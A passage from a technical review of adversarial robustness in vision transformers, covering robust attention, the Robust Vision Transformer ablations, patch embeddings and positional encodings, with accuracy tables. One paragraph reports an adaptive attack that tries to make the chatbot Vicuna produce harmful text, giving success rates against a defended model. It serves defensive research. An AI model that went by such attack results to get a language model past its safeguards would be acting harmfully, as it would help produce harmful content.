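A robust average protects against an outlier only while the outlier has less than about half of the attention weight, and Attention-Fool pushes the weight directly towards that threshold. For example, suppose the clean tokens have value 0, the attacked token has value 8, and the robust average drops tokens more than γ = 4 from the ordinary output. If the attacked token's logit rises by 5, it gets 43% of the attention and the ordinary output is about 3.5. The attacked token is then 4.5 away, so it is dropped and one update returns the output to 0. If the logit rises by 6, the attacked token gets 67% of the attention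 and the ordinary output is 5.4. The clean tokens are now too far away, so they are dropped instead and the update moves the output to 8.

In tests by Hou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 4/255 reduced a standard ViT's accuracy from 98.7% to 1.8%. The results row for the modified ViT lists 98.4% clean accuracy and 48.1% under this attack, but it combines the best setting for each column. The setting that scored 48.1% had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, and the one with 98.4% clean accuracy kept only 6.2% under the same attack. On ImageNet, the modification raised the reported accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 0.1% to 23.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 88.6%.

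The attacks also appear to have been too weak. With six updates and γ = 4, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255 was 77.4% under PGD but 76.0% under FGSM. PGD takes many steps, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM, which takes one. Either PGD was badly tuned or its gradients were unreliable. Unreliable gradients are quite plausible, because a token with a weight of exactly zero passes no gradient back. The image tests used only FGSM and PGD, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain is real.

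Hou and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in view, on a language model, trying to make the chatbot Vicuna produce harmful text. The defence used a different penalty, Huber's, which is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. At a Huber threshold of 0.3, attack texts prepared on the unmodified model succeeded 91.8% of the time against that model and 21.8% against the defended one. When the attacker optimised against the defended model itself, the success rate after 20 queries was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for the original. The defence therefore reduced attack success by only about 9 points, rather than 70. Its benefit on images may not shrink as much, but this is the only evidence on the question, and it isn't encouraging.

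The same doubt applies to *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025), which leaves the attention formula unchanged and adds ten learned tokens to the sequence. These tokens take some of the weight in every softmax and contribute their own values. Training adjusts only the added tokens, so that the network's features for an attacked image match its original features for the clean one. With the large version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 1.8% to 60.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.2%. But Pulfer and colleagues computed the attacks on the network without the added tokens, assuming that the defender keeps them secret. They concede that an attacker might train similar tokens to build a better attack. Training takes under 200 steps with eight images each, so an attacker could try this with little compute.

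## Changing one component at a time: the Robust Vision Transformer experiments

The designs in the previous section all alter attention, on the assumption that attention matters most. Mao and colleagues tested the other parts as well. They changed one component of DeiT-Ti at a time, trained each variant on ImageNet-1k and compared its robustness with the original's. They then combined the changes that helped into a new network, the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT).

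All of these networks had standard training. Mao and colleagues attacked them with FGSM and with five steps of PGD at a step size of 0.5/255, both with a budget of 1/255, and did not run AutoAttack. Their main text discusses the ablations almost entirely in terms of FGSM accuracy. The PGD and corruption scores are in an appendix, which contradicts the main text in two places. The table below combines results from the main text and the appendix, and its last two columns give retention, calculated from the other numbers.

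| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE | FGSM retention | PGD retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 | 30.9 | 8.6 |
| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Tokens-to-tokens embedding | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 69.6 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| Last two blocks on a coarser grid | 74.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 66.9 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| First four blocks on finer grids | 73.4 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 3.1 |
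| Eight heads instead of three | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 67.7 | 34.1 | 11.1 |
| Attention in local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 | 30.4 | 13.0 |
| Convolutional feed-forward layers | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 | 43.2 | 17.2 |
| Average pooling, no class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 16.6 |

The two largest gains come from putting convolution into the feed-forward layers and dropping the class token, neither of which changes the attention formula. Mao and colleagues also tried several positional embeddings, but only removing them altogether made much difference.

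### How large a difference has to be

Mao and colleagues report one figure per variant, with no spread over repeated training runs. The test set is large enough that sampling error is only about 0.2 points, but two runs of the same design can differ by more than that. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results for networks trained three times from different starting weights on a 100-class version of ImageNet. DeiT-S had a mean PGD accuracy of 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.17 points, about a sixth of the mean. A modified transformer had a mean of 9.4% with a standard deviation of 2.36 points, about a quarter of the mean.

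If the same proportions held for DeiT-Ti's 6.2%, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. The 0.6-point PGD gains from the convolutional patch embedding and the coarser final grid would then be indistinguishable from run-to-run variation. The 1.5-point drop from tokens-to-tokens and the 2.8-point rise from local windows would be borderline, while the gains of about 6 points from the convolutional feed-forward layers and average pooling would clearly exceed it. This estimate is rough because the dataset and attack settings were different.

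The attacks were also weak. Mao and colleagues used five steps of PGD, which left DeiT-S with 16.7% accuracy at ε = 1/255. *Patch-Fool* (2022) reports lower accuracy for DeiT-S at ε = 0.003, about three quarters of that size, with 11.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 7.7% under AutoAttack. The five-step results therefore overstate robustness considerably, and perhaps unevenly across the variants.

### Convolution in the feed-forward layers

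Mao and colleagues took the convolutional feed-forward layer from two earlier designs, LocalViT and CeiT. It adds a depthwise convolution, so each feature of a token also receives input from the same feature in neighbouring tokens. The block now mixes tokens twice, globally through attention and locally with fixed weights.

FGSM accuracy rose from 22.3% to 31.9% and PGD accuracy doubled. The mCE also fell by 6.1, the largest improvement from any single change. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to the layer letting nearby tokens exchange information while, unlike local windows, keeping attention's long-range connections intact.

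Extra capacity is an unlikely cause, because convolutions with the usual 3 by 3 filters would add only about 83,000 weights to DeiT-Ti, or 1.5%. Widening the feed-forward layer also doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) varied this layer's width throughout the network in 108 architectures and found no clear overall effect on accuracy under shifts in the data, although the widths ranged only from 3 to 4 times the token size.

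Two later results support the idea that local mixing itself helps. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that averaging every token with its neighbours improves robustness but somewhat lowers clean accuracy. *AdaNCA* (Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk, 2024) inserts two or three small modules between the blocks of existing transformers. Each module applies depthwise convolutions followed by a two-layer network, and repeats this a few times.

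Xu and colleagues tested the result with APGD-DLR, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. The modification raised the accuracy of ConViT-B, which combines attention with a soft preference for nearby tokens, from 16.9% to 26.3%. A ConViT-B with extra layers reached 20.5%, even though it had more parameters than the modified network, so size explains less than half of the gain. The accuracy of Swin-B rose from 15.6% to 25.1% with the modification, while an enlarged Swin-B reached 15.9%. Under five-step PGD, Swin-B gained only 2.8 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the attack.

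Besides convolution, the modules have other components, such as random updates during training. Xu and colleagues removed these one at a time from a small Swin trained on 100 classes. The complete module raised retention from 12.3% to 22.4%, and retention stayed at 19.0% or higher whichever component they removed. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on any single one of these components, though they didn't test the convolutions alone.

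The appendix probably misreports the convolutional feed-forward variant's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. It lists 31.9%, up from 20.3%, but 31.9% is also the variant's FGSM accuracy, and it is higher than the 30.0% that the complete RVT-Ti scored on ImageNet-Sketch. The variant's gain on ImageNet-R, from 32.6% to 39.0%, is more plausible.

### Dropping the class token

Replacing the class token with an average of the patch tokens raised FGSM accuracy from 22.3% to 28.4% and PGD accuracy from 6.2% to 12.0%. Clean accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the improvement comes from higher retention.

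Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to translation invariance. An average of patch tokens ignores where each token lies in the image, as in a CNN, whereas the class token has no such invariance built in. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) adds that a class token can still learn translation invariance from training. The results on the other test sets also fit the explanation poorly. A network that generalised better because of translation invariance should do better on shifted data too, yet accuracy fell from 32.6% to 32.5% on ImageNet-R and from 20.3% to 20.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, and mCE improved by only 1.1.

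The logit path is another possible explanation. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) describes the class token as a form of pooling in which a single learned query sets each patch's weight. An attacker who shifts these weights changes the vector that the classifier receives, as in the class-token attack of Lovisotto and colleagues. Average pooling gives each of the 196 patch tokens a fixed weight of 1/196, so the attacker has to disturb many tokens to change the result. Random corruptions rarely exploit the logit path, which would explain why the gain appeared almost only under attack.

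No experiment has tested this directly, for instance by measuring how far an attack moves the class token's weights. But the noise results in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* fit the same pattern. Its preferred method also pools by attention, with a query taken from one of the input tokens, and it withstood noise better than the other pooling methods. Weights that depend on content can help a model ignore noise while still giving an attacker something to manipulate.

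If this explanation is right, dropping the class token does involve attention. The patches still attend to one another exactly as before, but attention no longer determines how they are combined at the end.

### Patch embedding

Mao and colleagues tried two alternatives to the standard single-matrix patch embedding. One passes the image through a few convolutional layers first. The other, tokens-to-tokens, starts with small overlapping pieces of the image and merges neighbouring tokens in several steps, using self-attention. In the main text, they conclude that low-level detail helps robustness and rank tokens-to-tokens first because it reached 25.4% under FGSM. Under PGD, however, it scored 4.7%, below the original's 6.2%. They acknowledge this reversal in the appendix and recommend that researchers use several benchmarks.

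A fall of 1.5 points in a single run would be weak evidence on its own, but the same pattern appears in larger networks that Mao and colleagues tested. T2T-ViT-14, which uses the tokens-to-tokens embedding, scored 40.9% under FGSM and 11.4% under PGD, compared with 40.7% and 16.7% for DeiT-S. T2T-ViT-24 scored 46.7% and 17.5%, compared with 46.4% and 21.3% for DeiT-B. In all three cases, tokens-to-tokens did at least as well as the plain embedding under FGSM, the one-step attack, but worse under PGD, the five-step attack.

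Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found a larger drop with stronger attacks. At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, T2T-ViT-14 kept 37.1% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 12.9% under AutoAttack. DeiT-S kept 48.9% under the same PGD attack, and a version of DeiT-S trained with help from a CNN kept 43.1% under AutoAttack. They also found that tokens-to-tokens helped against one-step attacks.

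They trace the weakness to fine detail. They split each PGD perturbation into low-frequency (slowly varying) and high-frequency (rapidly varying) parts and added each part to the image separately. At ε = 0.01, T2T-ViT-14 kept 75.8% accuracy against the low-frequency part but 3.1% against the high-frequency part, while ViT-S kept 59.8% and 40.4%. An embedding that picks up edges and textures improves clean accuracy, but small perturbations can easily imitate or erase these features. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) likewise found that richer ways of making tokens do not necessarily improve robustness.

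*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) gave convolutional embeddings a fairer test, this time under adversarial training. Singh and colleagues replaced the patch embedding of ViT-S with four convolutional layers, each halving the resolution, and measured AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. They repeated the comparison as they improved the training recipe step by step.

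| Training recipe | Patch embedding, clean | Patch embedding, AutoAttack | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| + start from a standardly trained network | 66.8 | 39.1 | 71.2 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 65.2 | 39.2 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.2 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

The convolutional embedding added 2.6 to 5.2 points at every step. Retention under the last recipe rose from 63.6% to 66.3%, so the higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain. The embedding also improved robustness to kinds of perturbation not used in training. Under an l1 constraint, which limits the total change over all pixels, accuracy with the last recipe rose from 15.1% to 26.7%. Singh and colleagues found smaller gains under AutoAttack, of 1.7 to 3.6 points, in a network that uses depthwise convolution instead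 of attention, so the benefit doesn't require attention.

In the ablation on DeiT-Ti, the same kind of change gained 0.6 points under PGD, which is too little to treat as an improvement. The training method may explain the difference. Standard training lets a network rely on fine detail that an attacker can alter, but adversarial training penalises this and may leave the network with only the useful part of what the convolutions extract.

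### Stages and heads

DeiT uses a single 14 by 14 grid, but many later transformers copy the layout of CNNs. They start with a fine grid and few features per token, then merge tokens and add features. Mao and colleagues kept the number of blocks at twelve and moved some of them to finer or coarser grids.

Putting the first four blocks on finer grids (two on 56 by 56 and two on 28 by 28) cut PGD accuracy from 6.2% to 2.3%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. Moving the last two blocks to a 7 by 7 grid raised FGSM accuracy to 24.3% and lowered the mCE by 4.2. Mao and colleagues conclude that robust transformers should avoid fine grids and reduce the resolution late. They don't explain why fine grids reduce robustness, but the effect is consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding about fine detail, since each token on the finest grid represents a patch of only 4 by 4 pixels.

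The evidence that a coarser grid helps is weaker than the evidence that fine grids hurt. Blocks on the coarser grid have 384 features per token instead of 192, and a block with C features has about 12C² weights. Widening two blocks therefore adds around 2.7 million parameters to a network of 5.7 million, and the benefit may come from size alone. Size can't explain the harm from fine grids. One variant combined fine early grids with the coarse final one, which gives it roughly 7 million parameters. It reached 76.4% clean accuracy, but only 17.5% under FGSM and 1.9% under PGD.

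In the experiment on attention heads, Mao and colleagues kept the total number of features at 192 and divided it among 1 to 12 heads. PGD accuracy rose from 4.3% with one head to 8.2% with eight, then slipped to 8.0% with twelve. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 69.0% to 73.9% and then slipping to 73.5%. They attribute this to several heads supplying complementary views of the image until additional heads become redundant. The share of clean accuracy retained under PGD also rose, from 6.2% to 11.1%, so higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain in robustness. The differences between 6, 8 and 12 heads are too small to identify a best number.

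*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reports a similar experiment on Swin, where the paper's own robustness score also rose with the number of heads. Clean accuracy fell, apparently because each head had fewer features. The effect of more heads on clean accuracy therefore differed between the two networks.

### Do local windows harm robustness?

Local windows are the only change in the table that restricts which tokens can attend to each other. When Mao and colleagues gave DeiT-Ti non-overlapping windows like Swin's, its FGSM accuracy fell from 22.3% to 21.0%. They suggest that the loss of long-range connections is part of the reason.

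Most of that fall comes from lower clean accuracy. The original network retains 30.9% of its clean accuracy. If the windowed network, whose clean accuracy is 69.1%, retained the same share, it would score 21.3%. It actually scores 21.0%, a retention of 30.4%, so lower clean accuracy explains all but 0.3 of the 1.3 points. Under PGD, the windowed network scores higher than the original, 9.0% against 6.2%, which the main text doesn't mention.

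The PGD figure is probably what Mao and colleagues measured, rather than the result of two swapped rows in the appendix, because the other columns fit the stated order. The windowed network has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, the row in question has the worst mCE, and the text of the appendix confirms that the 4.7% belongs to tokens-to-tokens. Windows may resist iterative attacks slightly better, five steps may have been too few to attack them properly, or the training run may have been lucky.

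Window attention looks worse in comparisons of complete networks. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, Swin-T had a PGD accuracy of 7.3% and DeiT-S 16.7%. *Patch-Fool* reports AutoAttack accuracies of 35.8% for Swin-T and 51.9% for DeiT-S at ε = 0.001, and attributes the difference to global attention. But Swin also starts on a 56 by 56 grid, and in the ablations, fine early grids reduced robustness more than windows did. The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) has the same layout without Swin's windows, and the PGD accuracy of its small version was even lower, at 3.1%. Swin's early stages could therefore explain the whole gap between Swin and DeiT.

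The deficit also varies with model size and between studies. Swin-B and DeiT-B both scored 21.3% under PGD in tests by Mao and colleagues. For Swin-S at ε = 0.001, *Patch-Fool* reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 43.3%, but Shao and colleagues report 7.9%. The two papers' PGD results for the same model are much closer, at 47.2% and 40.0%. Nothing in either paper explains such a large disagreement on AutoAttack. Until someone resolves it, AutoAttack results for Swin models with standard training are poor evidence of how windowed attention affects robustness.

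The ablation results are clearer for corruptions and shifts in the data. The mCE rose from 71.1 to 76.9, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 32.6% to 28.7%, below the 31.2% that the lower clean accuracy alone would predict. Local windows therefore probably do some harm on unusual images, but it is still unclear whether they make a standardly trained transformer easier to attack. The evidence from adversarially trained Swin models has to be considered separately, because adversarial training changes which features a network relies on.

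### The combined network

RVT combines five of these choices: a convolutional patch embedding, a coarser grid for the final blocks with no fine grids at the start, a larger number of heads, convolutional feed-forward layers and average pooling. Attention stays global and keeps its usual formula. Mao and colleagues chose the convolutional embedding over tokens-to-tokens because the computation for tokens-to-tokens grows with the square of the image size. This choice also avoided the variant that had done badly under PGD.

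The small version, RVT-S, has the same 22.1 million parameters as DeiT-S and needs almost the same amount of computation. The other networks in this table have between 24 and 29 million parameters.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 36.1 |
| ResNet-50, second version | 79.0 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 65.5 | 5.9 | 42.5 |
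| PVT-Small | 79.9 | 26.6 | 3.1 | 66.9 | 18.0 | 40.1 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.7 | 7.3 | 62.0 | 21.6 | 41.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 | 18.9 | 42.2 |
| RVT-S | 81.7 | 51.3 | 26.2 | 50.1 | 24.1 | 46.9 |

RVT-S beats DeiT-S on every test, with a PGD retention of 32.1% compared with 20.9%. The two models are the same size, so this is better evidence for the design than the comparison between RVT-Ti, which has 8.6 million parameters, and DeiT-Ti, which has 5.7 million.

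The two ResNet-50 rows list networks with the same size and computation, so the difference in their robustness presumably comes from training. That difference is 11.6 points under PGD, more than the 9.5 points separating RVT-S from DeiT-S. RVT used DeiT's training settings, so the comparison with DeiT is fair, but RVT's lead over ResNet-50 could come mostly from its architecture or mostly from its training.

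RVT's advantage over DeiT on corruptions shrinks as the networks grow. Its mCE is 12.9 lower at the tiny size, 4.5 lower at the small size and only 1.2 lower at the base size. Its advantage under PGD doesn't shrink in the same way (5.5, 9.5 and 6.1 points at the same sizes). An ablation on DeiT-Ti alone would therefore overstate how much these components improve corruption robustness in a large network.

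The effects of the changes nearly add up for clean accuracy but not for accuracy under PGD, although Mao and colleagues say that they add up. Under PGD, convolutional feed-forward layers alone gained 6.5 points over DeiT-Ti and average pooling alone gained 5.8, but RVT-Ti, which has both and three further changes, gained 5.5. RVT-Ti's accuracy under PGD is 11.7%, lower than the 12.7% of the variant with only convolutional feed-forward layers, even though its clean accuracy is much higher. The two changes may protect against the same perturbations, or one of the other three may reduce robustness when combined with the rest. Training networks with every pair of changes would show which, but Mao and colleagues report only the single changes and the final design.

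RVT has also kept its lead under somewhat stronger attacks. Xu and colleagues tested RVT-B*, the base version with two techniques that Mao and colleagues added, position-aware attention scaling and patch-wise augmentation. Its accuracy under APGD-DLR was 21.9%, compared with 15.6% for Swin-B and 16.9% for ConViT-B. The comparison is slightly uneven because this RVT was also trained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection. That probably doesn't explain the lead, since Shao and colleagues found that such pre-training does little for adversarial robustness.

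Xu and colleagues also tested an RVT that adjusts how widely each token is averaged with its neighbours and is trained with an additional loss. Its mCE was better than RVT-B*'s (44.7 against 46.8), but its accuracy under APGD-DLR was lower, at 17.7%. A change that improves robustness to corruptions can therefore reduce robustness to adversarial attacks, even in a network designed for both.

### Combinations under adversarial training

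Testing single changes can also mislead by showing too little. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) turned a ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows several features from transformers, and adversarially trained each intermediate network for 16 epochs. They measured accuracy on 1,000 images at a perturbation size of 4/255, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

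The ResNet-50 scored 28.1%. Cutting the image into patches at the input gave 27.4%, and replacing the usual activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU gave 29.6%. If the two effects simply added, a network with both changes would score 28.9%. It scored 33.4%, and adding depthwise convolution raised that to 35.0%. With 1,000 images the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so neither change alone had a detectable effect, but the combined gain is clear. A researcher who tested each change alone would have discarded the patch input, even though the better network uses it.

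The result for the patch input also seems to conflict with that of Singh and colleagues, who improved ViT-S by replacing its patches with convolutions. But ViT-S had no convolution to begin with, while the network here already had it everywhere, so the best way to feed in the image seems to depend on the layers that follow.

In *RBFormer*, Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023) come closest to repeating the RVT experiments with adversarial training and AutoAttack. They added convolution to the embedding and the classification head, and compared a plain layout with several staged ones, including Swin's. They report that their final design improves on the original structures by 16.12% on CIFAR-10 and 5.04% on ImageNet-1k. But they didn't separately test either of the two changes that helped DeiT-Ti most. Every variant averages its tokens, so there is no comparison with a class token, and when they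 added convolution to the blocks, they replaced linear layers in the attention and feed-forward halves together.

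## What positional embeddings do for robustness

Removing the positional embedding raised DeiT-Ti's mCE from 71.1 to 82.4, the largest increase from any change Mao and colleagues tried. The embedding has only 37,824 parameters (197 × 192), under 1% of the network's weights, and is the same for every image.

### Attention treats an image as an unordered set

Let P be a matrix that shuffles the tokens. The queries, keys and values then undergo the same shuffle, and since softmax works row by row, the attention formula gives:

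$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^\top P^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)PV = P\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Without positional embeddings, shuffling the patch tokens changes the order of self-attention's outputs but not their values. Layer normalisation and channel mixing process each token separately, so they preserve this property. The class token's output and the average of the patch tokens therefore stay the same, and a DeiT without positional embeddings gives a photograph the same label however its 196 patches are arranged. This isn't true of RVT, because the convolutions in its feed-forward layers depend on which tokens are neighbours.

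In *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) shuffled some of the patches in each image and counted how often DeiT-S still predicted the same label. The label stayed the same for 64.3% of images with the usual positional embeddings and for 100% without them. Without the embeddings, clean accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 77.5%, so the network could classify most ImageNet photographs correctly without information about patch positions.

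### Five ways to add position

DeiT's learned embeddings are called absolute because each position i has its own vector p_i. The network is not given the grid layout of the positions but learns it during training. When Ren and colleagues projected DeiT-S's embeddings into two dimensions, the points formed a grid in the same order as the patches.

Sinusoidal embeddings are also added to the tokens, but a formula fixes them in advance. For a patch in column x and row y, half of the vector consists of pairs

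$$\sin(\omega_j x),\;\cos(\omega_j x), \qquad \omega_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

and the other half contains the same functions of y. Here d is the length over which the frequencies spread. Because sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b), the dot product of two such vectors depends only on how far apart the patches are.

Relative encodings leave the tokens alone and change the attention logits:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j + b_{ij}}{\sqrt d}$$

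The term b_ij depends on the horizontal and vertical offset between patches i and j. It can be a learned number for each offset, or the dot product of the query with a learned vector for that offset. A 14 by 14 grid has 27 × 27 = 729 possible offsets.

An input-conditioned encoding computes each position vector from the image itself, usually with a depthwise convolution over the surrounding tokens:

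$$p_i = \sum_{u} w_u \odot x_{i+u}$$

Here u runs over the offsets within a small window, w_u holds one learned weight per feature, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The convolution treats missing neighbours beyond the border as zeros, which gives the network some information about where the edges of the image are.

Rotary encodings turn each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. They split the vector into pairs of features and rotate each pair at its own rate, and versions for images use both the row and the column. If R_i is the rotation for position i, the logit becomes:

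$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

so it depends on the offset between the patches as well as their content. Every attention layer applies the rotation, whereas DeiT adds its embeddings once, before the first block. A rotation preserves length, so it can't enlarge a perturbation of a query or key.

Position could limit what an attacker achieves through the logit path. Ignoring layer normalisation, and writing W for the combined query and key matrix, the dot product in the first layer splits into four terms:

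$$(x_i+p_i)\,W\,(x_j+p_j)^\top = x_iWx_j^\top + x_iWp_j^\top + p_iWx_j^\top + p_iWp_j^\top$$

The last term contains no pixels, so no attack on the image can change it. In the earlier example with 196 equal logits, raising one logit by 5 gave its token 43% of the weight. If this term had put that logit 3 below the others, as it might for a distant patch, the same rise would give the token e²/(e² + 195), or under 4%. Training could equally raise the logits of nearby patches, which would make those patches easier to exploit. A positional embedding could therefore affect robustness even though it doesn't depend on the image, but nobody has measured how much this fixed term protects a trained network.

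### Removing or replacing position in DeiT-Ti

Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti without positional encoding and with four of these encodings, but not rotary. They used the same weak attacks as in their other ablations. Retention in the last column is calculated from the other numbers.

| Encoding | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | FGSM retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
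| None | 68.3 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.3 | 12.0 | 23.1 |
| Learned absolute | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 | 32.6 | 20.3 | 30.9 |
| Sinusoidal | 72.0 | 21.9 | 5.9 | 71.9 | 31.4 | 20.2 | 30.4 |
| Learned relative | 71.8 | 22.3 | 6.1 | 71.6 | 32.5 | 18.6 | 31.1 |
| Input-conditioned | 72.4 | 21.5 | 5.3 | 72.5 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 29.7 |

Lower clean accuracy accounts for only 1.2 of the 6.5 points the network lost under FGSM without positional embeddings. If it had retained 30.9% of its clean accuracy, as the network with positional embeddings did, it would have scored 21.1%, but it scored 15.8%. Accuracy also fell by 2.6 points under PGD, though random variation between training runs could account for much of a drop that small.

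The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is the most informative result. If the network had retained the same share of its accuracy on sketches as the original, it would have scored 19.2%, but it scored 12.0%. Mao and colleagues conclude that a transformer needs position to learn features based on shape. This makes sense because an object's outline usually crosses many patches. A network that can't tell how the patches fit together has to rely on the colour and texture inside each one, and sketches contain little of either. Noise, blur and compression also damage fine texture more than overall layout, which would explain the large rise in mCE.

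The choice among the four encodings made little difference. FGSM accuracy varied by 0.8 points, PGD accuracy by 0.9 and mCE by 1.4, which is too little to rank the encodings from one training run each. Mao and colleagues single out the input-conditioned encoding as less robust because its position vectors depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the pixels also changes the vectors. This mechanism is plausible, but the results hardly test it. The encoding's largest shortfall is 2.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which involves no attacker. The relative encoding lost nearly as much there, even though its learned vectors don't change with the image.

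### Training on shuffled patches

Shuffling the patches during training keeps the positional embeddings but makes them useless, since any patch can appear with any embedding. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2021) trained a ViT-B/16 on shuffled images and tested it on unshuffled ones. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about 5 points less than the same network trained normally. But on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, it lost 17 points, close to half of the original accuracy. Without positional embeddings, DeiT-Ti also lost more on ImageNet-R (8.3 points) than on clean images (3.9 points). Cues inside the patches are thus enough for most ordinary photographs but fail much more often on paintings and cartoons.

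Qin and colleagues then tried to discourage networks from relying on such cues. They rotated each patch of an image separately, which ruins the overall shape, and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class for these images. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.4% on ImageNet-C and from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R, while clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2%. The gains are small but consistent with the shuffling experiment.

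Ren and colleagues improved robustness with a method that shuffles patches, but it left most patches with reliable positions. Their best version of DeiT-S shuffled only about 3% of each image's patches. It gave those patches a shared "unknown" embedding so that the network didn't learn false positions, and an extra loss trained the remaining embeddings to encode their grid coordinates more accurately. Shuffling without the shared embedding lowered clean accuracy from 79.8% to 79.2%, whereas the full method raised it to 80.5%.

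Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 19.2% to 21.6%. The reported improvement in mCE, from 54.6 to 40.78, is much harder to believe, because it would put a 22-million-parameter DeiT well ahead of RVT-B*, the largest RVT, which scores 46.8. According to a footnote, an earlier version of the paper gave error rates that were not divided by AlexNet's, and 40.78 may be left over from that version. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate always raises the number, so the true improvement would be smaller.

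Training a network to solve a jigsaw puzzle of image patches can also help against attacks. In *Jigsaw-ViT*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained DeiT-S on this task alongside classification. For the puzzle, the network saw half of an image's patches without positional embeddings and had to predict where each one came from. The classification task kept its positional embeddings.

| Attack | Budget | DeiT-S | With the jigsaw task |
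|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4/255 | 29.0 | 34.1 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 4/255 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4/255 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Square Attack, 50 queries | 16/255 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 16/255 | 7.2 | 16.9 |

Gradient masking can't explain the gain under Square Attack, but the protection is modest. Two more steps of PGD nearly halved the improved network's accuracy, and a longer attack would probably bring both networks close to zero. The jigsaw task may also work simply by making training harder. Chen and colleagues trained a version that kept the positional embeddings in the jigsaw task, even though they reveal the answer, but compared it only on clean images and on training sets with wrong labels. Its clean accuracy was just 0.2 points lower, so it is unclear how much of the gain under attack depends on learning about position.

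### Does the network tie its features to positions?

These experiments measure how position affects accuracy, but not what happens inside the network. Mannes (2026) examined the tokens themselves in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*. Mannes trained networks of about 22 million parameters, the size of DeiT-S, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Some networks had learned, sinusoidal or rotary encodings, and some had none. Another group had learned embeddings but received the patches in a new random order at every training step, much like the shuffled training of Qin and colleagues.

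Mannes measured whether nearby tokens resemble each other. For every pair of tokens i and j, let S_ij be the cosine similarity of their vectors at some layer and D_ij the number of grid steps between them. The Spatial Similarity Distance Correlation (SSDC) is the rank correlation between similarity and closeness:

$$\text{SSDC} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\,\{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

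A high score means that tokens close together on the grid have similar vectors. Neighbouring patches of a photograph usually look alike, so even an untrained network without positions scored between 0.57 and 0.64. The score alone therefore can't show whether a network uses position.

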